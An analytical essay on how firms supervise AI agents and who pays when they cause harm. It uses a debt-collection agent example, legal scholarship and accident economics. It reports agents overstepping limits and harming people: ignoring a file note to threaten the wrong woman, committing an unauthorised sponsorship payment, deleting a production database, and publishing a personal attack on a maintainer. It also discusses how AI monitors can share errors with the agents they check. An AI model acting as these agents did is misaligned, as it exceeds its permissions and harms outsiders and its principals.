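Employers also rely on workers' own reasons to behave well. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) considers how this changes when the worker is an AI system. He starts from the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what can go wrong when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent, in the economist's sense). The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. The conventional remedies are to design incentives, monitor the work and enforce the rules. Kolt argues that these remedies might not work for AI agents, because their decisions are uninterpretable and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

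In Kolt's main example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may delegate to other agents. A human employee would have many of the same questions, but she would also know that she could be fired for fraud.

The three remedies fail to different degrees in the invoice case. If the firm pays its clerk a bonus for collecting debts, it can withhold the bonus when she harasses someone, and she will probably care, but the agent has no salary to lose. The firm can change the agent's goal, for instance by counting only undisputed payments, but the agent may then find a way to discourage disputes. The firm can still monitor samples and totals, though not each of 5,000 decisions a day. Enforcement weakens the most, because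 the firm can only switch the agent off or change it after the harm.

Not everyone thinks this calls for new law. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that neither delegation nor the misalignment it can cause was new. Legal 500 reports that he stressed governance and accountability under the existing rules. Kolt, by contrast, thinks new technical and legal infrastructure is needed. But both treat using an agent as a form of delegation and want someone to be accountable for it.

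Kolt's argument is a good reason to rely more on limits. A shop can trust its clerk with the key to the safe because she has a reputation and a wage to protect. It has less reason to trust an AI agent with the key. A limit works even if the agent has no motive to behave, provided that the agent cannot get around it.

### Using one AI system to check another

The firm could also have a second AI system read every demand and the log, and block any demand that lacks good evidence of identity. Unlike the credit controller, it could read all 5,000 decisions in a day without getting tired. Brokers are starting to explore something similar. The types of agent Ruppert lists include some that monitor trading for market manipulation and others that look for fraud.

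Suppose the collections agent would send ten wrong demands a day, and the checker caught 90% of the mistakes in a trial. The firm might expect one wrong demand a day to get through. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If six of the ten demands are wrong because the agent treats an unusual name as proof of identity, and the checker does the same, it will approve all six. It will also miss 10% of the other four, so about 6.4 wrong demands a day will get through instead of one.

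The firm might not have learned this from the trial. If it tested the checker with obvious mistakes, such as a demand for the wrong amount, a 90% score is weak evidence of how the checker handles the mistakes the agent actually makes. A better trial would use the agent's own past errors, though a new firm won't have many.

Two systems are more likely to share errors if they use the same underlying model or similarly trained ones. Buying the checker from another developer may help, but not if both systems read the same out-of-date customer record, since even a system that made no mistakes would then reach the wrong answer. Like a human reviewer, the checker needs information that the agent did not use, such as a date of birth from a separate source.

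A second system also adds something to supervise. FINRA suggests that firms using AI in their supervisory systems consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. Someone has to assess these and deal with the good letters the checker blocks. This is much less work than reading every letter, so the checker may still be worth having. But the firm shouldn't treat its approval as an independent check without evidence that it is one.

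### Does this count as supervision?

Most of these controls loosely fit the ordinary parts of supervision. The firm instructs the agent beforehand through rules and approval requirements. Logs, audits and alarms let the firm watch the agent's work in bulk, and the stop control lets the firm halt it. Limits on access are harder to classify, because they work whether or not anyone has explained them to the agent.

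There is a good case for calling this supervision. Employers have long supervised skilled workers mainly through the conditions of their work. A hospital manager decides which operations a surgeon may perform, reviews her results and can suspend her. The UK Supreme Court found a similar framework of control sufficient in the football referees case. Brokerage regulators already use "supervision" this way. The SEC criticised Knight's "supervisory procedures" without suggesting that anyone should have approved each order.

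The main objection is that an agent can do harm without exceeding the permissions its employer granted. The agent was allowed to search for addresses, write to debtors who had moved and threaten court action. Its letter to the woman was within the daily cap and triggered no alarm. The log recorded a search and an email, like thousands of others. The credit controller would have stopped the letter if she had known the facts, but none of the firm's limits covered what was wrong with it. A surgeon working within her permissions also judges each patient, so her judgment gives the hospital some protection that the invoice firm may not get from its agent.

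The firm can answer that it gave the agent permissions that were too wide, and that it should have required a matching date of birth from the start. In this case that is probably right, because mistaken identity is an obvious risk in tracing debtors. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion article by an adviser at a security company, argues that excessive privileges could become evidence of negligence. But the answer works less well for harms nobody foresaw, because a limit, like an instruction, has to describe the problem in advance. The firm could keep narrowing the permissions until they allowed almost no harmful act, but by then the agent might be sending only fixed reminders to confirmed customers, which an ordinary billing program could do.

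So the firm can fairly say that it supervises its collections operation, and it may be able to show how rarely the agent writes to the wrong person. But it did not supervise the decision to write to this woman. The controls were meant to make reviewing each case unnecessary, so nobody at the firm considered whether she owed the money.

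## Should an autonomous system be treated as an employee, a tool, a contractor or a product?

Nobody at the invoice firm decided to threaten this particular woman, so whether the firm has to pay her may depend on how the law classifies the agent. If the agent counts as an employee, the firm could be liable for the letter without having done anything wrong itself, but if it counts as a tool, she has to show that the firm was at fault.

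That is fairly easy in the original case, because the firm never required a matching date of birth. A second case shows the differences between the classifications more clearly. Suppose the firm tested its agent thoroughly, limited its permissions and put a note on the customer's file saying not to write to the woman at the new address, because she is a different person with the same name. The agent had followed thousands of such notes, but it ignored this one and sent the threat. Assume a court would find that the firm took all reasonable care, and that in both cases the law compensates the woman's kind of loss.

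| The agent counts as | The employer pays if | Supervision this presupposes | Original letter | Ignored note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Its own carelessness caused the harm | Reasonable care in instructing, watching and stopping | Firm probably pays | Firm probably does not pay |
| An employee | The agent did its job in a way that would be careless for a person | A right to control the work, used or not | Firm pays | Firm pays |
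| A contractor | It chose or equipped the agent carelessly | Care beforehand, but no direction of the method | Firm may pay | Probably nobody pays |
| A product | It used the product carelessly (the developer pays for defects) | Mainly safeguards that the developer built in | Firm, developer or both | Developer, but only if there was a defect |

The last two columns are predictions, not settled law.

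### A tool

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* treats computer programs as tools. In comment e to section 1.04, which defines who counts as a person, the Institute wrote that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that, on the Institute's reasoning, only a person can be an agent, and a person in this sense must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Programs can do neither, so they are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much like animals and inanimate objects. The Institute's notes mention a case in which dogs counted as instruments under an armed robbery statute.

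In 2006, the Institute wrote that programs have this status "at present". Powell argues that it meant automated systems, which follow their programming in anticipated settings, and not autonomous systems, which must handle unexpected ones. Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. As a statement of current law, though, the Institute's comment has wide support. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, although he suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as they become more autonomous.

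Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer the tool view for practical reasons. AI agents are "fundamentally software", so nobody has to manage them with incentives and penalties, as they would a person. Engineers can restrict them through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another. Desai and Riedl still find agency law useful as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority. They think engineers have so far overlooked one item on that list, the duty of loyalty.

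If the agent is a tool, the firm can't claim that somebody else sent a letter the agent wrote. In contract law, that is often enough to bind the firm. American statutes on electronic transactions provide for contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the decision to use such a system supplies the necessary intent.

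To succeed in negligence, the woman has to show that the firm was careless in how it chose, instructed, watched or stopped its tool, not only that it was the sender. She can probably show this in the original case, but she can't when the agent ignores the note, so she then has to pay for her own solicitor.

English law offers two ways around this, but neither helps her much. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises a UK legal statement under which a business cannot be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person. The business can be vicariously liable for an employee whose negligence led the system to do harm, and it can be liable for breaking a duty that it cannot pass to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. In the case of the ignored note, no employee was careless, and a firm does not normally owe a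 stranger a duty of that kind.

Discrimination law has the same gap. Harassment under the UK's Equality Act requires conduct by a person, so vicarious liability is unlikely even when the AI system has replaced staff, according to Mondaq's *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool*.

### An employee

If a clerk had ignored the note, the firm would have had to pay however careful it had been, at least in the United States, England and France. So under the tool view, a firm can reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software that makes the same mistakes. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, warns that some corporations have already noticed this and are rapidly automating to limit their legal risk. He, Anat Lior and Pinchas Huberman would hold firms liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees, but for different reasons and on different conditions.

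Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the people who control an AI system should pay for injuries it causes, without proof of fault. The system has no money, so it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay a court award. Lior compares this to a judgment-proof clerk injuring somebody, where the victim can still collect from the employer.

Lior's main reason is deterrence. The victim can't protect herself from a system she knows nothing about, and the system can't respond to the threat of damages, but the business behind it can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. Lior uses the word "agent" only to identify who has to pay, not to give the system rights or duties. The firm would be liable for both letters. It might even be liable for a letter that a careful clerk would have sent, since Lior advocates strict liability for AI accidents generally.

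Under Diamantis's stricter test, a corporation employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The corporation is then liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. The collections agent clearly meets the benefit condition because it brings in the firm's money.

Whether it meets the first depends on what control means. The firm chose the goal, granted the permissions and could switch the agent off, but it did not direct the search or the wording of the letter. If substantial control meant directing each step, the test would exempt the most autonomous systems, which are best able to replace staff. The test works better if control means the power to decide what job the system does, what it can access and when it stops. Courts already accept roughly that degree of control as sufficient in cases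 involving surgeons.

Huberman would make a business liable for "tortious" harm that an autonomous machine causes in the course of its deployment. The word "tortious" is the main obstacle to any version of the employee analogy that stays close to existing law, because vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the worker, and a machine owes nobody a duty. Huberman accepts that, on the traditional analysis, harm from a machine that no human handled carelessly is legally similar to harm from a natural event, such as a storm that blows off someone's roof.

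Huberman doesn't expect negligence law to solve this, because he thinks people will often be unable to foresee what an adaptive machine does. He may be too pessimistic if courts ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, an answer that *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes from *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024). But the claim over the ignored note fails even though the firm knew that its agent might disregard a note one day, because the firm took reasonable care.

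Huberman's own solution is to take an "intentional stance" towards the machine, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour by its apparent goals and reasons rather than its internal mechanics. Negligence law already treats people similarly. As Huberman notes, it measures their outward conduct against an objective standard and does not judge their character or concern for others. A court could measure a machine's conduct the same way. It would have to adopt the legal fiction that the machine owed the woman a duty, but it would not have to find that the machine has a mind. Huberman describes such machines as pure legal agents without legal personhood.

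In the case of the ignored note, a court would ask whether a careful clerk who had read the note would have written to the woman. The clerk would not have, so the firm would pay, and nobody would have to find out why the agent ignored the note. If the customer's bank had confirmed the wrong address and a careful clerk would have believed the bank, the firm would not pay. The employer would be strictly liable, as it is for human employees, but only for conduct that would have been wrong in a person.

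The comparison to a clerk is less useful when an agent works in a way that no clerk would. Huberman's definition also covers only machines with bodies, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. It excludes an agent that only sends emails, though his argument doesn't seem to depend on a body.

Several parties might also count as an AI agent's employer. *AI Agents are not ready* objects to the whole comparison partly because agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does. In the invoice case it would be odd to ignore the firm, which picked the debtors and kept the money, but the developer also had some control and earned a fee, so both might meet Diamantis's two conditions. *AI Agents are not ready* also objects that liability cannot deter an AI agent, but vicarious liability puts pressure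 on the employer instead.

### What the agent intended

Some wrongs require intent. Suppose the agent had falsely told the woman that a court had already ruled against her. She might want to sue for deceit, but nobody at the firm meant to deceive her.

Gervais and Nay think the law can deal with this, because legal intent has never depended only on what a person was thinking. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore separate an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whether its conduct counts as intentional, and whose conduct it is in law). A court could attribute the false statement to the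 firm and treat it as intentional without giving the agent any legal status.

They propose five factors for deciding when to do so, which Mondaq summarises. These are not an established test, but under the proposal a court would consider how far the system exceeded its instructions, whether it persisted towards a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and the setting in which it operated.

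The account is most convincing in areas such as contract, where the law already looks only at outward conduct. It is less convincing for the original letter, because negligence does not require intent, and an agent's determination to reduce unpaid invoices is poor evidence that it meant to frighten a stranger. Gervais and Nay also write that existing doctrines, including respondeat superior, already attribute a machine's conduct to the people behind it. For a careless letter, this skips the step of establishing that the machine had a duty and broke it, which Huberman tries to do.

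### A contractor

When a firm tells an AI agent what result it wants and leaves the method to the agent, the arrangement resembles a store owner hiring an electrician. The owner is generally not liable for the electrician's negligence. Autonomy makes an agent less like a tool and more like a worker, but it also weakens the comparison to an employee, because a worker whose methods nobody directs looks more like a contractor.

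Yao accepts the contractor comparison for agents that receive a goal and choose their own steps. In one of Yao's examples, taken from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

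Yao argues that a request for a speaking slot should not authorise an agent to make a five-figure commitment. If the agent could do so with no spending cap and without asking for confirmation, liability may fall on the developer or deployer that gave it so much freedom. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts.

That seems reasonable for a private person using someone else's product. It helps the collections firm less, because besides setting a goal, the firm connected the agent to its email and let it send threats without approval. Even if the agent were a contractor, the firm could be liable for how it equipped the agent.

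If the firm equipped the agent carefully, the woman may have nobody to sue, because the agent, unlike the electrician, has no business or insurance with which to pay her. The agent is not a contractor by the standard that the UK Supreme Court applied to Barclays' doctor, who was in business on his own account. The control test suggests that the agent is a contractor, because it chooses its own methods. Among people, that test is a rough guide to who runs a business, since those who choose their own methods often do, but AI agents choose their own methods without running a business.

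Treating the system as a contractor would also reward firms for giving poor instructions, because a firm that wrote ten pages of rules about threats would look more like an employer than one that wrote a single sentence.

Gervais and Nay note that under the law of several US states, an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Powell discusses such companies as an indirect way for a system to acquire legal personality. The collections firm could set one up, let its agent run it and hire the company to chase debts. The woman could then sue the company, but it might own only £50 and a software licence. Powell points out that state legislatures could end such arrangements by amending their statutes.

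The comparison makes more sense when the contractor is a real company. If the firm pays an established agency to collect its debts and the agency uses the AI agent, the agency is an ordinary contractor. The woman can sue the agency, but the court still has to decide whether the AI agent is the agency's tool or something like its employee.

### When the agent leaves its task

Employers are not liable for everything their human employees do. If a delivery driver goes two streets out of his way for a coffee, American courts call it a detour, and his employer usually remains liable for his driving. If he takes the van to another city to visit a friend, they call it a frolic, and his employer is generally not liable.

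Yao applies this distinction to AI agents. When an agent replaces its assigned goal with another, it is on a "computational frolic", and the user is no longer liable. The developer is strictly liable instead, because it built a product that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

Yao would have courts answer four questions from the agent's log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
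- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider?

The second question separates a frolic from ordinary work. If the harmful step was a means to the assigned goal, the agent was still doing its job, even if nobody had authorised that step.

By this test, the collections agent acted within its job throughout, because it searched for the address and sent the threat to get an invoice paid. The PocketOS agent arguably did too, since it deleted the database to get past a login problem that was holding up its task.

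Agents may usually do harm by pursuing their assigned goals too hard, because they have no personal errands to distract them. Gervais and Nay tested how firmly one agent kept to its goal by asking it to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaging the work with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and it sometimes changed programming languages to get around a problem. When it gave up, it acknowledged what had stopped it. A short programming task is weak evidence of what an agent would do after months of writing to debtors. But if agents mostly do harm by pursuing their goals too hard, employers will seldom escape liability by arguing that an agent acted outside the scope of its employment.

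Some conduct is harder to classify. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after failing to get its code accepted. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the project and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before it was published. The agent might have been trying to get its code accepted, or the attack might have had nothing to do with the task. Yao treats the case as mixed, with the assignment as ordinary delegation and the attack as closer to a frolic. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent and whether the operator had ignored warning signs.

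The reasons for releasing an employer from liability are also weaker when the worker is an AI agent. A driver on a frolic is pursuing his own purposes, and the victim can at least sue him. If an AI agent strays from its task and the employer is released, the victim can sue only the developer, which may blame the employer's instructions. The developer and the employer may also control the records the victim needs. Yao suggests that courts should draw conclusions against whoever was responsible for a missing or incomplete log.

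### A product

If an autonomous system is treated as a product, claims for the harm it causes go to its developer. In the United States, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks. The employer is liable only for its own careless use, such as turning off a safety feature. The developer then has to provide much of the supervision, and can build in instructions, alarms and requests for approval before it sells the system.

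American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made strict liability largely unavailable. Gervais and Nay report that courts in recent AI cases have begun to analyse it as a product, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

In the original case, the woman could argue that a debt-collection product should not threaten anyone before checking who they are. Yao says a reasonably designed agent should get confirmation before high-risk acts, show its sources and how uncertain it is, check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A judge can more easily determine whether a product has these features than whether one of its outputs was reasonable. The developer might be liable if the collections agent had no way to ask for approval before making threats. If the firm had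 switched that feature off, more of the blame would move to the firm, though Yao would not let one broad permission excuse every legally serious act.

The ignored note is a problem for this approach. Suppose the agent had all four features and obeyed 999,999 notes in a million, and no known design did better. Product law would judge the agent's design, which would probably not be defective, so the developer would not be liable. But a clerk with the same record would have been careless the one time she ignored a note, and her employer would be liable because employment law would judge that single act. Huberman adds that a machine's harmful behaviour may come from something in its surroundings rather than from a fault in how it was designed, built or operated.

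Gredka-Ligarska's 2025 article on the "AI worker" deals with harm that an AI system causes without being defective. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products, and employers for harm caused by human employees, so neither rule covers it.

Other scholars have proposed vicarious liability as the best solution, and Gredka-Ligarska examines whether it is. She defines the best model as one that can deal with AI's autonomy, complexity, opacity, ability to learn and interaction with its environment, and that gives injured people a real chance of compensation.

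Vicarious liability does well by those criteria in the case of the ignored note, because the woman would not have to explain the model's reasoning, find a defect or prove that the firm supervised badly. It would do less well where there is no human conduct to compare with the agent's, because a claimant would still have to show that the agent's conduct was a wrong.

Another option is to hold manufacturers liable for harm even when the product has no defect. *Liability for Robots* proposes that the manufacturer pay whenever neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. It recommends this rule, called "manufacturer residual liability", partly because it would encourage manufacturers to develop safer robots. Under this rule, the developer would pay for the harm caused by the ignored note.

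### Strict liability under another name

Calling the agent an employee can make a large legal change look small. The court seems to be applying a familiar doctrine, but the firm now pays for harm that involved no human fault. A clerk who ignores a note has been careless, whereas an agent that does so is careless only because the court attributes carelessness to a machine. A legislature that wanted strict liability for AI systems would have to say so and decide which businesses and kinds of harm it covered, while a court that extended employment law could avoid those questions.

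Lior says openly that she wants strict liability and that choosing a legal analogy is a policy decision, not a search for the closest resemblance. She also quotes Judge Cardozo's 1926 warning that legal metaphors begin by liberating thought and "end often by enslaving it".

The objection has less force against Huberman's proposal, which makes the firm liable only for conduct that would be wrong in a person. But if judges took every bad result as proof that the agent had fallen below that standard, the proposal would become strict liability in practice.

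Treating the agent as a tool is also a choice about who bears the loss. It leaves the woman with the loss from the ignored note, and a judge who calls the agent "just software" doesn't have to explain why she should bear it. Resemblance can't settle the classification either, because the agent resembles all four categories. It is software like other tools, a company sells it as a product, it does a clerk's job as an employee would, and it chooses its own methods as a contractor does.

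## Who should bear the loss when supervision fails?

Suppose a firm's AI agent ignores a note on a file and sends a threatening letter to the wrong woman, who then needs a solicitor. Nobody at the firm was careless, so blame doesn't determine whether the woman, the firm or the developer should pay the solicitor. Economists who study accident law look instead at how each rule would change what people do before the next accident. A firm that has to pay for its agent's mistakes might restrict the agent, use it less or buy a better one, even if it could not have caught this letter.

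### Why employers pay for human workers

The law could let injured people sue only the careless worker. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compared that rule with vicarious liability and found that the choice sometimes makes little difference. Suppose a courier can pay any judgment against him, and he and his employer can bargain easily. If the law makes the courier pay, they can agree that the employer will reimburse him. If the law makes the employer pay, they can agree that he will reimburse the employer. They would probably reach the same arrangement under either rule, so he would drive the same way.

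The rule matters more when the worker can't pay. Suppose the courier has $20,000 and causes an accident that costs a pedestrian $200,000. If she can sue only him, she bears most of the loss. The courier has too little reason to drive carefully, because he risks only a tenth of the harm. He and his employer also have a reason not to insure him, since they profit from his inability to pay. And the business makes too many deliveries, because it can sell them for less than their full cost, including injuries.

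Vicarious liability makes the employer take the whole $200,000 into account. If the employer can cheaply monitor how the courier drives, it can tell him to slow down and dismiss him if he doesn't. If it can't, it has to reward or penalise him according to whether he has accidents, which works badly when he has no money to lose. Sykes notes that vicarious liability could then make workers less careful. It makes each worker less valuable to the employer, so wages may fall, and a worker on lower pay has less to lose by causing an accident. He thinks this effect is probably minimal. Most couriers also hope to keep their jobs, so the employer can use raises and the threat of dismissal as well as fines.

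Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives two main reasons for vicarious liability: the worker's lack of money, and the employer's often better knowledge of how to prevent harm. For example, the employer may know that a load of waste is toxic when the driver does not. Shavell also points out that an employer can reduce accidents without changing the worker's behaviour, for instance by buying a tanker with a double wall.

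### What remains when the worker is software

An AI agent is an extreme case of a worker who can't pay damages, and an employer can't motivate it with the bonuses, fines and promotions that Sykes discusses. The benefit of shifting losses from a risk-averse worker to a richer employer also disappears, because the agent has no savings to lose.

The danger that vicarious liability will make the worker careless disappears when the worker is an AI system, since a lower wage can't weaken the motives of an agent that has no wage. Sykes noticed that a human worker's momentary lapse of attention similarly doesn't depend much on who will pay for it, so moving the cost to the employer does not cause more lapses.

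The collections firm still has some influence, because it can restrict its agent or switch to a better product, much as the waste company can buy a better tanker. But Shavell's point about knowledge is weaker here, because the firm may know less about the agent than the developer does.

Liability's effect on the amount of work depends least on supervision, because it requires no influence over the agent. If every thousand demands lead to $50 in compensation, the firm will treat the $50 as a cost, like postage, and stop sending the kinds of demand that bring in too little to cover it. A firm that could not instruct, watch or correct its agent at all could still decide how much work to give it, including none. This is a good answer to the argument that liability is pointless when supervision is impossible.

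### Negligence and strict liability in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's AI purchasing agent saves $3 a task compared with using staff. About one task in 10,000 goes wrong and costs an outsider $50,000, so the expected harm is $5 a task. Assume for now that staff doing the same work would harm nobody. The firm could have a person review every task, which would cost $8 a task and halve the expected harm. Or it could set a spending limit, which would cost $1 a task, mostly in delayed purchases, and cut the expected harm to $1.50 a task.

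| What the firm does | Saving after paying for the precaution | Expected harm to outsiders | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent without precautions | $3.00 | $5.00 | −$2.00 |
| Uses the agent and reviews every task | −$5.00 | $2.50 | −$7.50 |
| Uses the agent with a spending limit | $2.00 | $1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Keeps its staff | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the injured person's lawyer argues that somebody should have reviewed the purchase, and the court considers no other precaution. Review would have cost $8 per task to prevent $2.50 of harm, so the court finds the firm not negligent. The firm expects this and uses the agent without precautions. Over a million tasks it saves $3 million, while about 100 accidents cost other people $5 million, so society loses $2 a task even though the court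 judged human review correctly.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, so the last column of the table also shows the firm's profit. It would lose $2 a task without precautions and $7.50 with review, so it adopts the limit and gains $0.50. The court doesn't need to know that the limit exists, because the firm has its own reason to look for it.

Negligence leads to the same conduct as strict liability if the court does know about the limit. The limit costs $1 and prevents $3.50 of harm, so a firm without one is negligent and would have to pay the full $5. The firm therefore adopts the limit. Under negligence, however, it then keeps $2 a task, and the people it injures bear the remaining $1.50 of harm.

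That difference can affect whether the firm should use the agent at all. Suppose the agent saved only $2 a task. With the limit, the firm would gain $1 and outsiders would lose $1.50, so society would be better off if the firm kept its staff. The firm would do so under strict liability, because using the agent would lose it $0.50 a task, but under negligence it would use the agent and gain $1 a task.

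Shavell proves this more generally. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care for each task, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm from an accident. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes *x + p(x)h*. If the firm does *z* tasks and gains *b(z)* from them, the best outcome for society maximizes *b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*. Under strict liability, the firm maximizes the same quantity because it pays for the harm. Under negligence, a firm that has met the standard maximizes *b(z) − zx\**. It does too many tasks because it doesn't have to pay for the harm.

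The negligence rule also requires the court to know more. Under strict liability the court has to measure only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out what care was worth taking and find out what care the firm took. Shavell shows that a firm has too little reason to take a precaution that courts can't observe, such as a driver's habit of checking the mirror. Many precautions with AI agents may be like this. A court can see whether a firm had a spending limit, but it would find it harder to judge how much effort the firm put into imagining unusual cases when it tested the agent.

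A court that demands too much care does less damage in this example. If the court insisted on human review, the firm would lose $5 a task by complying. The firm would do better to break the rule, adopt the limit and pay for the accidents, as it would under strict liability. But a firm that isn't sure what the court will require may pay for extra precautions to be safe, and some firms might hire reviewers mainly to convince a judge that they were careful.

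Strict liability, however, works only if injured people recover their losses. In the example, the limit costs the firm $1 and saves it $3.50 in compensation if every victim recovers. It stops paying for itself once fewer than about 29% of victims recover. If only one in five does, the limit saves the firm just $0.70, so the firm drops it. A court could correct for this by awarding each successful victim five times the harm, but it would have to know how many others had failed to recover.

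The woman with the letter might well decide not to sue, since a lawsuit could cost more than she lost. Shavell gives an example in which harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which would cut the risk to 1%. A lawsuit would cost a victim 200, so victims don't sue, the injurer takes no care, and society loses 100. If victims were willing to sue, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost, including the occasional lawsuit, would fall to 4. Small losses spread over many people therefore need a cheaper remedy, such as a group claim or a regulator's fine.

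Strict liability probably leads to more claims than negligence, but each one is simpler because the parties don't have to argue about what care was reasonable. Shavell doesn't think theory can show which rule costs more to run. Strict liability can also make victims careless if they know they will be compensated. Courts can discourage this by reducing or refusing compensation to people who ignored an obvious precaution. Victims' carelessness matters little in the invoice case, because the woman had no reason to expect the letter and could hardly have protected herself from it.

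### When it pays not to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work). They argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to use while people's capacity to check its work grows slowly, so firms will use more and more of that work unchecked.

In their model, every task has two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the cost of having a person check whether the result is right, written as *w × t ÷ S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the result to prove right or wrong, and *S* is the checker's experience. That time is almost zero when a program fails to compile, but it may be years for an investment. Experience makes checking cheaper because experts recognise mistakes early,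 but if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive as they improve.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and verifies the result when checking costs less than its verification budget. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that pass both tests. For example, suppose agents can do 70 of 100 tasks for less than a person would charge, and firms can afford to check 40 of those 70. The verifiable share is 40%, and the other 30 tasks are worth automating but cost too much to check. If cheaper computing raises the number of tasks worth automating to 90 and firms can still afford to check only 40, the number of unchecked tasks rises from 30 to 50. Catalini and colleagues call these unchecked tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

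Firms still use agents there because they keep the savings and pay for only part of the harm. In the model, a firm chooses its verification budget to minimise what it spends on checking plus what it expects to pay for unchecked mistakes. The expected payment depends on how much agent work the firm uses, how much of it goes unchecked, how often the agents depart from what people wanted, and how much of the resulting harm the firm has to pay for. A firm that pays for none of the harm has only the checking to pay for, so it checks as little as it can. Firms spend more on checking if they pay for more of the harm or use more agents.

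Liability would still leave firms with some reason to check too little. Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that help other firms, and the firm isn't paid for this. They recommend making firms bear the cost of failures through strict liability or compulsory insurance, and having governments fund shared records of failures.

Catalini and colleagues' argument is almost entirely theoretical. They assume the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power rather than estimating them, and they only sketch the part of the model about liability. They cite other researchers' measurements, including a 16% fall in employment, relative to other occupations, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. They take this as a sign that firms are cutting the junior jobs in which future experts learn to check work. That may be right,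 but evidence about hiring doesn't show how much agent work goes unchecked, or how much more checking a given increase in liability would produce.

The purchasing agent also shows a limit of the argument. Human review costs $8 and prevents $2.50 of harm, so the agent's tasks fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. Strict liability would rightly make the firm adopt the spending limit instead of paying for review. The limit would not count as human verification in the model, because Catalini and colleagues treat any check that a machine can carry out as part of the automated work. A government that targeted the verifiable share might therefore push firms towards expensive reviews when a cheap limit would do more good.

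### Dividing the loss between employer and developer

Other businesses may also be able to prevent the harm, though the discussion so far has considered only the employer. The employer chooses the goal, what the agent can access and how much work it gets. The developer knows more about how it trained and tested the system, and may hear about failures at hundreds of other customers. In the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have asked for confirmation. The companies behind the coding tool and its model may also have been able to take precautions.

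One traditional answer is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian think this favours making the AI provider liable, because users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent or fix one they recognise. But providers may resist, since they can't anticipate how each customer will use the agent. For instance, the developer of the collections agent could not have set the right number of threats per day for this firm.

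When both parties can reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability gives that party too little reason to do so. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that current rules often do this. In their example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory or search component that caused the error is not.

Splitting the loss equally can weaken both parties' incentives to prevent harm. For example, the purchasing agent with its spending limit leaves expected harm of $1.50 a task. Suppose the developer could add a safeguard that costs $0.60 a task and prevents 60% of that harm, or $0.90. The safeguard is worth adding because it prevents more harm than it costs. But if the developer pays only half of the compensation, the safeguard saves it only $0.45 a task, so the developer has no financial reason to add it.

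Shavell shows that this is a general problem when several parties act separately and share strict liability, because each pays for less than the whole harm. In theory, negligence works better. If only one party is careless, that party pays for the whole harm, so each has a strong reason to meet the standard of care.

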